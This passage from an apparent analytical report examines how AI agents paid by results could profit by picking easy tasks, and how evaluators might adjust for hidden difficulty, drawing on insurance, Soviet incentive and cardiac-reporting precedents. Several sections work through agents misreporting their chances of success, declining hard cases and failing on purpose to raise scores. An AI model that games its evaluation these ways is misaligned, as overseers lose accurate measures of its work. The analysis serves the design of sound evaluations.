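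Liu and colleagues measured quality, wealth and trading patterns, but not whether agents bid for tasks that were easier than their success rates implied. When agents traded tasks, each completed task produced 58% more value, after subtracting computing costs, than when each agent did its own. Some of that gain could come from agents choosing work that suited their skills, which is useful selection. The market also discouraged agents from avoiding tasks, because the reward for a task with no bids rose until an agent took it.

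### Payment per resolved case

Some companies now promote paying for AI systems by results. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, cite guidance from Amazon that suggests paying a recruitment system a set amount for each candidate it successfully screens and another for each successful hire. They favour paying by results because charging by the amount of text encourages wordy output, and a flat subscription encourages providers to use cheaper models.

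Payment by results should encourage more effort on each case, but it also gives the provider a reason to avoid hard ones. Suppose a provider earns $1 for every complaint its customer-service system resolves and spends 30 cents on each attempt. On average, it makes money only on complaints that the system has more than a 30% chance of resolving. If the system can pass the others to the customer's own staff for free, the provider is better off when it does.

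The payment scheme simulated in *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) has the same weakness. A company uses AI to fix software and pays the AI provider 20% of the value of each verified fix. Under the alternative, the company pays for the amount of text the AI produces, so the provider also earns money from failed attempts.

A flat fee per success makes no adjustment for difficulty, so a provider can gain, even without private knowledge, by avoiding cases that anyone could see are hard. Contractors in the British Work Programme had a similar incentive. A higher fee for cases that look hard would reduce this incentive, but providers could still select on differences in difficulty that the fee doesn't reflect. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen discuss how payment affects effort and the choice of model, but give no data on which cases deployed systems accept or decline.

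## Whether growing capability widens the knowledge gap

An AI model gains from selection only if it knows more about its tasks than the risk model does. There is a simple argument that this advantage will grow:

1. More capable models are better at judging which tasks they will fail.
2. Evaluators' risk models improve more slowly.
3. Models are taking on work whose difficulty people can't judge.

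If all three premises hold, the standard deviation of hidden difficulty, $s$, rises with each generation of models, and the gain from selecting rises in proportion. Better self-prediction alone wouldn't guarantee a rise in $s$, because the evaluator's predictions could improve just as fast.

### Whether stronger models foresee more of their failures

Early results favoured the first premise. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had models answer questions and then estimate the probability that each answer was right. The estimates were informative and got better as models grew. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer, which worked well on familiar kinds of question and less well on new ones.

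Later results are mixed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, more capable Claude models appeared better at ranking coding tasks in advance by their chance of success, but most Claude models were still worse at this than several Llama and GPT models, so the trend may reflect Claude catching up. On longer software tasks, the models that solved the most were typically no better than the others at telling their successes from their failures.

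Blandfort and Pawar compared six small and medium-sized models with three frontier ones, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, on four evaluations of short questions. When the models had seen the questions, the frontier models' forecasts about themselves correlated with the results at 0.36 on average, against 0.32 for the smaller models. When the models had only a description of the test, the difference was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is possible. The frontier models' forecasts also fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. Any improvement therefore seems to come from understanding AI models in general, which an outside predictor could do too.

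Some tests make stronger models look more self-aware than they are. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models and found that more advanced ones scored higher overall, although most did much worse than people on metacognition and self-awareness. One of its tests poses a hard question and then asks the model whether it knows how to solve it. The model gets a point for saying yes after a right answer or no after a wrong one. A model that knows nothing about its own limits and always says yes would score 50% if it got half the questions right and 90% if it got nine in ten right.

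Capability also varies within a single model, because many models can spend more or less effort on reasoning. Lugoloobi and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B on three sets of maths problems. They predicted its success from its activations before it began to answer, using a simple predictor and a more flexible one. They also predicted its success from the words of the problem.

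| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | Discrimination from activations (simple) | Discrimination from activations (flexible) | Discrimination from words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

With more reasoning, the model solved more problems, but its success became harder to predict from the words and, with the simple predictor, from its activations too. Activations' advantage over words shrank from 0.10 to 0.06 with the simple predictor but grew from 0.11 to 0.18 with the flexible one, so these figures could support either side of the argument. The evidence is also limited because the predictor that used words is a weak stand-in for an outside observer, and there were few failures to predict at high effort.

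The first premise is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Models far stronger than any of these are now in use, and their self-prediction could be much better.

### How well outsiders forecast success

The second premise is that risk models lag behind. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) built something close to a general risk model for AI. They wrote 18 rubrics that rate a question's demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of social science, on a scale from 0 to 5 and above. An AI model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. For each of 15 models, a predictor then learned from past results which combinations of demands the model could handle.

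Average discrimination was 0.84 on questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. The table shows the results for the Llama family.

| Llama model, by number of parameters | Questions answered correctly | Discrimination, familiar tasks | Discrimination, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 21.6% | 0.785 | 0.733 |
| 3 billion | 37.8% | 0.813 | 0.791 |
| 11 billion | 46.3% | 0.820 | 0.799 |
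| 90 billion | 64.5% | 0.860 | 0.834 |
| 405 billion | 68.3% | 0.870 | 0.843 |

Larger models were easier to predict from outside, the opposite of what we would expect if growing capability widened the knowledge gap. The choice of questions may partly explain this pattern. Zhou and colleagues suggest the set had too few very easy questions to show what weak models could and couldn't do.

On new benchmarks, the predictor's discrimination fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for models that reason at length, but by only 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. The leading models now reason at length, so the larger drop is probably a better guide to the future than the Llama results. The study includes no models newer than early 2025.

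For coding agents, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, used a formula from educational testing:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the agent's ability and $\beta$ is the task's difficulty. They split an agent's ability into one part for the AI model and one for its scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools. For a new task, they estimated difficulty from the task description, the existing code, the reference solution and the tests that a solution must pass.

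| What the predictor had not seen before | Discrimination |
|---|---|
| Tasks from a familiar benchmark | 0.76–0.84 |
| A pairing of a familiar model with a familiar scaffold | 0.92–0.93 |
| A whole benchmark | 0.70–0.74 |

These scores overstate how well the predictor ranks tasks. They pool results from many agents, so the predictor gets credit for knowing which agents are strong. Predicting each agent's average success rate for every new task scored 0.66 to 0.73, even though this doesn't rank the tasks by difficulty. An agent deciding which tasks to take only needs to know how hard they are for it relative to each other.

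An evaluator can also know things that the agent doesn't. On one benchmark, a predictor that rated tasks from their descriptions alone scored 0.79, and adding the existing code, the solution and the tests raised this to 0.85. Agents normally can't see the reference solution, but a task that nobody has done before doesn't have one, so evaluators lose this advantage on the most novel work.

This method can't forecast the success of a model with no past results, but the wait for enough results may be short. When Ge and colleagues tested new pairings of model and scaffold, about 40 tasks were enough to estimate overall ability nearly as well without earlier results as with them. Learning about an agent's particular weaknesses would take many more tasks.

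### Human working time as a risk model

The time a task takes a person may also predict how hard it is for AI models. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, has timed or estimated how long skilled people need for about 170 tasks, mostly in software and research. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimated how hard each task is for AI models based on which models solved it. The logarithm of human time explained 81% of the variation in estimated difficulty.

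That is a strong relationship, but the tasks differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000. Telling a ten-second task from a five-hour one is much easier than ranking two tasks that each take an hour. An agent could exploit differences between hour-long tasks even if the risk model ranked every ten-second task correctly against every five-hour one.

The relationship also varies between kinds of work. METR (2026) reports that the tasks models can complete are 40 to 100 times shorter in visual computer use than in software. In a set of paid software jobs, price, which should roughly track an engineer's hours, did not correlate with a model's success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Human time is therefore least useful for long and unfamiliar work, which is the kind of work stronger models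 are moving toward. This supports the second premise for this particular risk model.

### An outside predictor as capable as the agent

An evaluator can give each task to a model as capable as the agent, along with a record of the agent's past results, and ask for a forecast instead of relying on human time or a fixed formula. This predictor improves as models get better at judging difficulty. The agent keeps an advantage only where difficulty depends on something peculiar to it, such as a gap in its memory that no other model shares.

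Hidden difficulty then has a shared part, which an equally capable outsider could work out, and a peculiar part. If the agent knows everything the outsider does and the outsider makes the best use of its information, the two variances add up:

$$s^2 = s_{\text{shared}}^2 + s_{\text{peculiar}}^2$$

Suppose one generation of a model has a shared part of 8 percentage points and a peculiar part of 6, so $s$ is 10. In the next generation the shared part doubles to 16 and the peculiar part stays at 6, so $s$ rises to about 17. An evaluator that keeps its old risk model would let the agent gain 70% more from selection, but if it used a predictor as capable as each generation of the model, $s$ would be 6 points in both.

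The widening argument therefore has to show either that evaluators won't update their predictors or that the part of difficulty peculiar to the agent is growing. On the second point, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in families of four near-identical questions. In families where at least three models failed somewhere, the question with the most failures accounted for 61% of failed attempts on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had fallen on a random question in the family. Results from other models on exactly the same task are therefore useful to an evaluator, even when the agent is one of the strongest available.

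A record of similar tasks is less useful, because a model that failed one question in a family was only slightly more likely to fail the others. But much of this unpredictability is luck. About half of the models' shortfall in reliability came from questions that a model got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and an agent may be no better than an outsider at predicting those failures.

These were single questions. The part of difficulty specific to each agent could be larger on long tasks, if success on them is as specific to each agent as conduct was in Blandfort and Pawar's evaluations. Nobody has measured whether that part grows with capability.

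### Whether people can tell what AI will find hard

The history of FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives some direct evidence on the third premise, which is about human judgement. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a lecture by one of the problem writers, reports that the organisers initially expected AI to stay below 5% for years, but models were scoring 10–25% within months. The organisers then invited thirty researchers to write a harder tier of problems suited to professional mathematicians. Models from April 2025 scored almost nothing on it. By October the best scored about 10%, and by the summer of 2026 Claude Fable had reached 90%.

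The experts badly misjudged how fast AI would improve, but they were right that the new tier would be harder for it. An evaluator can correct errors about the pace of improvement by refitting the risk model to recent results. Errors about which tasks are harder are more serious, because an agent can exploit them by choosing its tasks.

Open problems are a tougher test because nobody knows the solution when rating them. In 2026 Epoch AI collected about fifty, and the people who proposed and refereed them graded them in advance. By the autumn ten had been solved (see table), five by AI alone and five by people working with AI.

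| Grade given in advance | Problems | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | 22 | 6 | 27% |
| Solid result | 18 | 2 | 11% |
| Major advance | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| Breakthrough | 3 | 1 | 33% |

The grades did not predict which problems would be solved. The solve rate was 20% for the lower two grades combined and 22% for the upper two. But the upper two grades contained only nine problems, and the grades measure how important a solution would be, not how hard it would be to find. Some of the problems may also have no solution of the required kind, for which Epoch's estimate is 10–40%.

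*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) comes closer to a rating of difficulty. Bloom, who runs a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős, picked the 68 conjectures that looked most difficult and interesting from 652 open problems. Five AI models had up to $300 and 72 hours for each conjecture. In the results published in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved two and the others solved none.

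This fits the view that an expert can recognize what AI will find hard, but the study had no comparison group. Testing that view would require the same models to try the problems that Bloom passed over. An earlier search by a different system settled nine (2.5%) of 353 Erdős statements, which were chosen only because someone had already written them in a computer-checkable form. That rate is close to GPT-6 Astra's 2.9% on the hard list, but the comparison is almost meaningless because the systems differ. The models also had to write proofs that a computer could check, so some may have failed because standard results were missing from the proof library.

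Bloom says that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved earlier were obscure and needed only small changes to known methods. But at least three were famous and had resisted many attempts, including the unit distance conjecture from 1946. How long a problem has been open is also an uncertain guide to its difficulty. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) surveys 717 records of AI use on open problems and lists full solutions to questions posed in 1946, 1966 and 1968. Even the label "open" needs checking, because the survey's oldest entry, from 1913, is a statement that Trygve Nagell had proved in 1948.

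Judgements of difficulty can also change once a solution is known. A contributor to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) expects AI to solve many problems that mathematicians will find "hard to explain away as easier than expected with hindsight". Anyone testing how well people judge difficulty should therefore record the ratings before AI attempts the problems.

On easy questions, people's own experience can mislead them about what is difficult for models. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues had four people attempt each of 315 candidate questions. People did worst on maths and reasoning and best on vision, while models did best on maths and worst on vision. Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. In the final set, questions that all four people solved were no easier for models than those that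 only three solved.

Someone who judged the models' difficulty by their own would have ranked these categories roughly backwards. But Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had failed and on which failure would look absurd. Such questions are weak evidence of how often people are wrong across ordinary tasks, and on METR's much broader range of tasks, the time a task took humans was a good predictor of its difficulty for models. Kelly and colleagues also measured how well people answered, but didn't ask them to forecast the models' failures.

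The third premise holds best for work whose results are easy to check but whose difficulty is hard to judge beforehand. A computer can confirm a proof of an open conjecture with near certainty, but nobody can say in advance whether an AI model has a 5% or a 50% chance of finding one. The developer could estimate the chance by running the model repeatedly, but eight attempts at each of Bloom's 68 conjectures could cost up to about $163,000. If people couldn't check the results, there would be no reliable outcome to score.

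### When models succeed at nearly everything

However, as growing capability brings a model's success rate, $p$, closer to 100%, the limit of $p(1-p)$ on the gain per task offered shrinks towards zero. The table applies this limit to some of the results above.

| Model and tasks | Success rate | Largest possible gain per task offered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, *Humanity's First Exam* | 68.7% | 21.5 points |
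| GPT-6.2 Astra, *Humanity's First Exam* | 97.8% | 2.2 points |
| Best model of October 2025, hardest FrontierMath tier | About 10% | 9 points |
| Claude Fable, the same tier | About 90% | 9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra, Bloom's conjectures | 3% | 3 points |

On any fixed set of tasks, the room for selection grows as a model starts to succeed, peaks at 25 points when it solves half of them, and then shrinks. GPT-6.2 Astra would gain almost nothing by selecting among the easy questions.

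Harder tasks again leave a model room to gain from selection, and developers have good reasons to supply them. METR says that it and most other benchmark developers mainly build tasks that models can't yet do but may manage within a year or two. In training, developers learn most from tasks that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. Ge and colleagues suggest using their forecasts to pick such tasks. A developer who follows this advice keeps the model close to the success rate at which it could gain most from selection. The ceiling therefore protects an evaluator who keeps giving a strong model easy tasks, but offers little protection in training.

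### A test across model generations

A developer could test the widening argument by following one family of models over several generations. For each new model, the developer would gather new long tasks, about half of which the model solves, so that a changing success rate doesn't distort the comparison. The developer would record the model's difficulty signals before the work starts, then have the model attempt every task.

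The developer would then estimate $s$ against two outside predictors. One would be the predictor built for the first generation, adjusted only for the new model's overall success rate. The other would be the best predictor available at the time, such as another developer's equally capable model that has access to the agent's results on separate tasks.

| Change in $s$ over the generations | What it would mean |
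|---|---|
| Rises against both predictors | The gap is widening even for an evaluator that keeps up |
| Rises only against the old predictor | Updating the risk model is enough |
| Rises against neither | The agent's advantage isn't growing |

Each model should also predict the other models' results, as in Blandfort and Pawar's study. If a new model gets better at predicting every model's success, it has learned more about tasks in general, but if it improves only at predicting its own success, its knowledge specific to itself is growing.

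The test would need many tasks, because a change in $s$ is harder to detect than $s$ itself. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 10 percentage points, the developer would need about 1,500 tasks per generation. Detecting a rise from 5 to 7.5 points would take about 6,000. At $300 a task, even the smaller test could cost $450,000 for each model. A developer that already runs thousands of long tasks on every new model could avoid most of that cost by adding the forecasts to those runs.

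## Asking the agent how hard a case is

An evaluator whose risk model misses some of a case's difficulty could ask the agent to state its chance of success before starting, and use that figure in place of the model's prediction. If the agent answered honestly, it would gain nothing by choosing easy cases. But because its score would depend on its answer, it would have a reason to lie.

### Why the agent would answer zero

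Let $y$ be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $p$ the agent's real chance of success, and $r$ the chance it reports. If the agent's score is $y-r$, its average score is $p-r$, so it does best by reporting zero however easy the case is.

To discourage this, the evaluator can add a penalty for inaccurate reports, with $k$ setting its size:

$$y - r - k(y-r)^2$$

The average of $(y-r)^2$ is $p(1-p) + (p-r)^2$. The first part is luck and the second is the error in the report, so the average score is

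$$(p-r) - k(p-r)^2 - kp(1-p)$$

This is highest when $-1 + 2k(p-r) = 0$, which gives

$$r = p - \frac{1}{2k}$$

With $k=5$, an agent that believes it has a 60% chance reports 50%. The evaluator can correct for that, because it knows $k$ and can add the 10 points back. (The correction fails only for chances below 10%, where the agent reports zero.)

What the agent earns is a bigger problem. With its best report, its average score is

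$$\frac{1}{4k} - kp(1-p)$$

| Agent's real chance of success | Best report | Average score with $k=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | −0.19 |
| 80% | 70% | −0.75 |
| 60% | 50% | −1.15 |
| 40% | 30% | −1.15 |
| 20% | 10% | −0.75 |

The agent now prefers predictable cases to easy ones, because it scores as well on a task it will probably fail as on one it will probably solve. It could do better by reporting a zero chance of success and failing on purpose, which gives a score of zero. Honest work scores higher than that only if the agent is about 99% sure of success.

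A smaller penalty would help with this but make the reports less accurate. At $k=1$, the agent never gets less for succeeding than for failing, but it reports zero when its chance of success is below 50% and 50 points too low otherwise.

Oskam, van Kleef and Douven (2023), in *Heteroscedasticity of residual spending after risk equalization*, raise the related concern that health insurers may have reasons to select customers even when payments match expected costs exactly, because costs vary more in some groups than in others.

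### Honest forecasts and what they cost

The agent under-reports because of the $-r$ term in the score. Without that term, the agent would minimize its average penalty, $k(y-r)^2$, by reporting $r=p$. Statisticians call a rule that gives an agent its best average score for reporting what it believes a *proper scoring rule*. Hathidara's reward for stated confidence was one.

An evaluator can combine a proper scoring rule with a reward for success by using $y - k(y-r)^2$, where $y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and $r$ is the agent's reported chance of success. With $k=0.5$, the agent reports honestly and always scores higher by succeeding. But its average score is 0.72 on a task with an 80% chance of success and 0.28 on one with a 40% chance, so the score doesn't adjust for difficulty.

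No formula can fully solve this. Suppose an honest agent earned the same average score, $c$, whatever its chance of success. For any fixed report, the average score plotted against the agent's real chance is a straight line from its score for a failure to its score for a success. The line for a report of 60% must equal $c$ when the real chance is 60%. It can't exceed $c$ at any other chance, because an agent with that chance would then gain by reporting 60%. A straight line that reaches its maximum between its endpoints must be flat, so the agent earns $c$ whether it succeeds or fails. Full adjustment with honest reports therefore gives the agent no reason to succeed.

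### An agent's forecast includes its skill

The heart-valve specialist described earlier loses half as many patients as an average surgeon. If both surgeons forecast their own results honestly and the evaluator subtracts the forecasts from the actual results, both score zero on average. The specialist gets no credit for saving more patients because the forecast already included them.

An agent's chance of success is the chance an average agent would have plus the difference this agent's skill makes. Risk adjustment is supposed to subtract only the average agent's chance, but the agent's forecast includes both. If the agent improves, its honest forecasts will rise as much as its success rate, so its score won't change.

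Subtracting half of the forecast halves the gain from choosing easy cases, but it also halves the reward for skill. Dutch health insurance had an extreme version of this trade-off from 1993 to 1995, when public insurers bore only about 3% of the gap between their members' actual and predicted costs. Van Barneveld, Lamers and colleagues (1998), in *Mandatory Pooling as a Supplement to Risk-Adjusted Capitation Payments*, write that this removed nearly all the incentive to select members and to control costs.

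The evaluator could instead ask how well an average agent would do on the case. But the agent's own result is a poor check on that answer, because it also depends on the agent's skill. The evaluator would have to give some of the cases to other agents to find out whether the answers were honest.

### The Soviet bonus system

Soviet planners had a similar problem with factory managers, who knew better than the planners how much their factories could produce. If a manager's bonus depended on beating a target, the manager gained by persuading the planners to set a low one. In 1971 the Soviet Union introduced a bonus system meant to stop this. Weitzman (1976) worked out how managers should respond to it in *The new Soviet incentive model*.

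The planners set a tentative target and bonus. The manager can then choose a different target, and the planned bonus rises or falls by $\beta$ for each unit of change. At the end of the year, the manager gets $\alpha$ for each unit above the chosen target, or loses $\gamma$ for each unit below it. The system works only if $\alpha < \beta < \gamma$. Soviet rules required $\alpha$ to be at least 30% below $\beta$, and $\gamma$ at least 30% above it.

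Suppose the tentative target is 100 units, the tentative bonus is 1,000 roubles and the three rates are 7, 10 and 13 roubles. A manager knows the factory will produce 120 units.

| Target the manager chooses | Planned bonus | Adjustment at the end of the year | Bonus paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | +140 | 1,140 |
| 120 | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 |
| 140 | 1,400 | −260 | 1,140 |

The honest target pays best. If the manager isn't sure how much the factory will produce, the best target is the one that it has this chance of reaching:

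$$\frac{\gamma-\beta}{\gamma-\alpha}$$

With these rates the chance is 50%. Raising $\gamma$ to 16 increases it to 67%, so the manager chooses a more cautious target. Managers who dislike risk will be even more cautious.

Unlike the quadratic penalty, this system always rewards better performance. Once the manager has chosen a target, each extra unit of output earns 13 roubles up to the target and 7 beyond it. Weitzman also shows that a manager who is about to fall short will work harder to reach the target, as long as the effort costs less than $\gamma$ per unit.

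But the system doesn't take away the gain from easy work. Suppose an evaluator uses it for batches of 100 tasks, with the risk model's prediction of 60 successes as the tentative target for each batch. An agent that knows it will succeed at 80 tasks chooses a target of 80 and earns 1,200. With a harder batch, on which it would succeed at 40, it earns 800. In both cases, it earns 1,000, plus 10 for each success above the risk model's prediction or minus 10 for each one below. An ordinary risk-adjusted score would give the same results. The evaluator has learned which batch is easy, but an agent that can choose its batch still gains by choosing the easy one.

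The evaluator also learns little about single tasks from this system. When a task can only succeed or fail, the agent's average bonus changes linearly with its target, so its best target is either 0 or 1. With rates of 7, 10 and 13, it chooses 1 whenever its chance of success is above 50%, so the evaluator can't tell a 55% chance from a 95% chance.

Using what agents reveal this year to set harder targets next year gives them a reason to hold back, a problem Weitzman (1980) analyses in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*. Suppose this year's output becomes next year's tentative target, while the tentative bonus stays at 1,000. A factory that produces 120 units in both years earns 1,200 and then 1,000. If it holds output down to 100 in the first year, it earns 1,000 and then 1,200, which is the same total for less work. The Soviet reform reduced this problem, at least in principle,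 by fixing the targets and rates for five years at a time. Weitzman had no data on whether the new system worked, only scattered reports that some enterprises had trouble understanding it.

### A menu of contracts

Weitzman suggested using the same scheme for government projects, such as an experimental reactor, whose cost the builder can predict better than the government can. In the 1980s the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole developed a general theory of such contracts, in which the agent chooses from a menu. One contract pays a fixed price, so the agent keeps whatever it saves. Others reimburse some of the agent's costs, which lowers its risk but also lets it keep less of any savings. An agent that expects an easy job takes the fixed price, so its choice reveals how hard it expects the job to be.

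Suppose a hard job costs 100 and an easy one costs 90 when the agent makes no effort to save money. The agent can save an amount $x$ on either job, but the effort costs it $x^2/40$. An agent that bears all its costs will save 20, one that bears half will save 10, and one that bears none will save nothing. The evaluator wants both jobs done, so each contract has to cover at least the agent's costs and effort.

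| Share of costs borne by the agent with the hard job | Evaluator pays for the hard job | Evaluator pays for the easy job | Total | Gain to the agent with the easy job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90 | 90 | 180 | 10 |
| Half | 92.5 | 85 | 177.5 | 5 |
| None | 100 | 80 | 180 | 0 |

In the middle row, the agent with the easy job would break even at a fixed price of 80. If it took the contract meant for the hard job, it would bear half of a bill 10 lower than the hard job's, and so come out 5 ahead. The evaluator therefore has to offer it a fixed price of 85 to stop it from pretending its job is hard.

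The agent with the easy job gains nothing only in the last row, where the agent with the hard job has no reason to save money. The cheapest of the three menus leaves the agent with the easy job some gain. In Laffont and Tirole's theory, too, an agent with private knowledge keeps some benefit from it unless the evaluator gives up on motivating effort where the work is hardest.

### Insurers that name their costliest members

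Dutch health economists proposed something like a menu for each insured person. Before each year, an insurer would name a small share of its members. A common pool would take over those members' costs and receive the payments the insurer would have received for them. The insurer would still bear everyone else's costs.

Because the insurer can name only a few members, it does best to name those with the largest expected losses, who are the people it would otherwise most like to avoid. If it expects to receive 2,000 guilders for a member who will cost 9,000, naming that member saves it 7,000. If it would receive the same amount for a member who will cost 1,500, naming that member loses it 500.

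Van Barneveld and colleagues tested the idea on the 1992 costs of about 50,000 members of one Dutch insurer. They assumed the insurer would name the members with the highest bills in the previous year. They compared this with two other ways of sharing the same amount of cost, one covering all bills above a threshold and the other an equal share of everybody's costs. The table shows how much each method reduced the predictable losses on unprofitable members.

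| Members named | Share of all costs pooled | Insurer names members | Pool covers bills above a threshold | Pool covers an equal share of all costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% | 26% | 20% | 10% |
| 2% | 14.2% | 36% | 28% | 14% |
| 3% | 17.7% | 42% | 33% | 18% |
| 4% | 20.4% | 47% | 37% | 20% |

Naming members works best because it directs the money to losses that the insurer could foresee, while much of the money under the other two methods goes to losses caused by bad luck.

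Like the menus, the pool still lets the insurer gain on easy cases. When the insurer named 2% of its members, its expected profit on a person who had no medical costs the year before fell only from 783 guilders to 623. People who just missed being named became slightly less attractive to the insurer, which had to help pay for the pool but got no relief for them.

The payment formula in that study used little more than age, sex, region and disability, which made large losses easy to find. Oskam (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Incentives for Risk Selection in Health Insurance Markets*, simulated a pool on top of the much better Dutch formula of 2021. In this version, the regulator rather than the insurer picks the 1% of people with the largest predicted losses, using past bills and older medical data. The formula underpaid for these people by an average of €6,050 a year. Pooling them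 reduced the average underpayment for people with chronic diseases by 42%.

*High-risk pooling for mitigating risk selection incentives in health insurance markets* (Withagen-Koster, van Kleef and Eijkenaar, 2024) had insurers choose instead, using a survey in which people described their own health. The 1% with the largest predicted losses cost only €2,359 more than the insurer received for them. The two studies used different years and formulas, but Oskam also concludes that past spending predicts losses better than survey answers do. An evaluator should therefore check what it can learn from its own records before asking the agent.

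Pooling, like paying insurers more for people with high past spending, weakens the incentive to control costs, because an insurer has little reason to limit bills it doesn't pay. Withagen-Koster and colleagues estimate that pooling 5% of people would reduce the incentive to select by 43% and the incentive to control costs by 4.4 percentage points. That looks like a good trade, but the estimate comes from a simulation, and Oskam knows of no country that has tried this kind of pool.

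### Flags that reviewers can check

Massachusetts asks doctors to report facts about a patient's condition rather than predict the outcome. The state has required public reporting of hospitals' death rates after angioplasty and similar procedures since 2003. In 2006 a group of doctors recommended recording three signs of extreme danger that the standard form left out: coma on arrival, a need for cardiopulmonary resuscitation as the procedure began, and a need for mechanical or other circulatory support during it. Hospitals could flag a procedure with any of these signs as "compassionate use", and trained physicians reviewed the flags.

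*Improvement in mortality risk prediction after percutaneous coronary intervention* (Resnic, Normand and colleagues, 2011) covers 29,784 hospital admissions over two years. Of these, 5,588 were high-risk, involving a severe type of heart attack or cardiogenic shock. Only 96 of the high-risk admissions qualified for the flag, but 69.8% of the flagged patients died, compared with 5.7% of all high-risk patients. The flagged patients made up less than 2% of the high-risk group but accounted for about a fifth of its deaths.

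Adding the flag raised the risk model's discrimination from 0.87 to 0.90. The improvement was modest because so few patients had a flag, but for those who did, it multiplied the predicted odds of death by 27, which would turn a 10% risk into one of about 75%. Without the flag, a doctor who treated such a patient would have put their own score at serious risk. The study didn't test whether the flag made doctors more willing to treat these patients.

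The flags also avoid the problem with skill. A coma makes a case harder for any doctor, so adjusting for it doesn't remove the credit for skill. An AI model could similarly flag that a task's tests contradict its instructions or that a file is missing. The developer can check such a claim without trusting the model's view of its own chances. But flags can't capture a doctor's unease about a patient, or anything else the agent knows but can't point to.

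Reviewers do reject some flags. Mass-DAC's *Adult Percutaneous Coronary Intervention in the Commonwealth of Massachusetts* (2015) reports that hospitals flagged 163 procedures in the 2013 fiscal year and that reviewers accepted 81% of them. By then, the criteria included certain dangerous blockages of the heart's arteries. Doctors couldn't use the flag for complications they had caused during an earlier test. The reviewers were volunteers, mostly doctors from the hospitals under review, who would have understood the cases well but may have been lenient with one another.

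Massachusetts had a second category, "exceptional risk", for dangers that neither the risk model nor the first flag covered, such as a major artery about to rupture in a patient having a heart attack. Doctors had to explain in a letter why the procedure was the patient's best or only chance. Hospitals submitted 19 such cases in 2013, and reviewers accepted fewer than 11.

The state removed accepted cases from the analysis, which creates a different incentive. Suppose a patient had a predicted 20% risk of death. If the patient died, removing the case subtracts one actual death and 0.2 expected deaths from the hospital's totals, which helps the hospital. If the patient survived, removal subtracts only the 0.2 expected deaths, which hurts it. Hospitals submitted their records after patients had left or died, so they had a reason to request removal only for patients who had died. Asking hospitals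 to make the claim before the procedure would solve this, although that may be impractical in an emergency.

### Leaving out the hardest cases

In 2006, New York stopped counting patients with cardiogenic shock in its published death rates for these procedures, because of concern that doctors were avoiding such patients. James McCabe, Robert Yeh and colleagues compared New York with four other states, using the records of more than 45,000 patients who had a heart attack with shock. Medical Xpress' *Excluding high-risk cardiac patients from public reporting linked to improved outcomes* (2016) reports that these patients became 28% more likely to have the procedure in New York, compared with 9% in the other states. Deaths in hospital fell by 24% in New York and 9% elsewhere.

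The death rates include patients who didn't have the procedure, so doctors couldn't have lowered them just by choosing whom to treat. The fall in deaths is therefore fairly good evidence that the published scores had been keeping some patients from useful treatment. But the change also gave doctors a reason to diagnose shock in borderline cases, because the diagnosis kept a patient out of the score. If they did, the patients recorded as having shock would have been healthier on average, and some of the fall would come from the extra diagnoses.

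The exclusion didn't fully solve the problem. *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (Clark, 2016) reports that New York's doctors still performed the procedure on these patients less often than doctors in the comparison states. Healio's *Rates of invasive treatment for cardiogenic shock lag in NY* (2016) describes a second study, led by Sripal Bangalore, which also found that treatment rose but still lagged behind states without public reporting. Some doctors may not have trusted the new rule, or may have been slow to change their habits. An exclusion also leaves doctors unscored on the patients for whom skill may matter most.

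### Overstated severity

When an agent gains by making cases look hard, an evaluator that relies on its reports has to expect exaggeration. In Medicare, private plans supply the diagnoses that determine their own payments, and this accounts for the extra $22 billion in MedPAC's estimate.

Audits can deter false diagnoses, but only if they are frequent or the penalties are large. Suppose a diagnosis raises the payment by $3,000 and an audit catches a false one with probability $a$. The plan has to repay the $3,000 and also pay a penalty $F$. Cheating loses money on average only if

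$$F > 3000 \times \frac{1-a}{a}$$

If auditors catch 5% of false diagnoses, the penalty for each one has to be more than $57,000. If they catch half, just over $3,000 is enough. Massachusetts can review every flag because it has fewer than 200 a year, but Medicare has tens of millions of enrollees, many with several diagnoses each.

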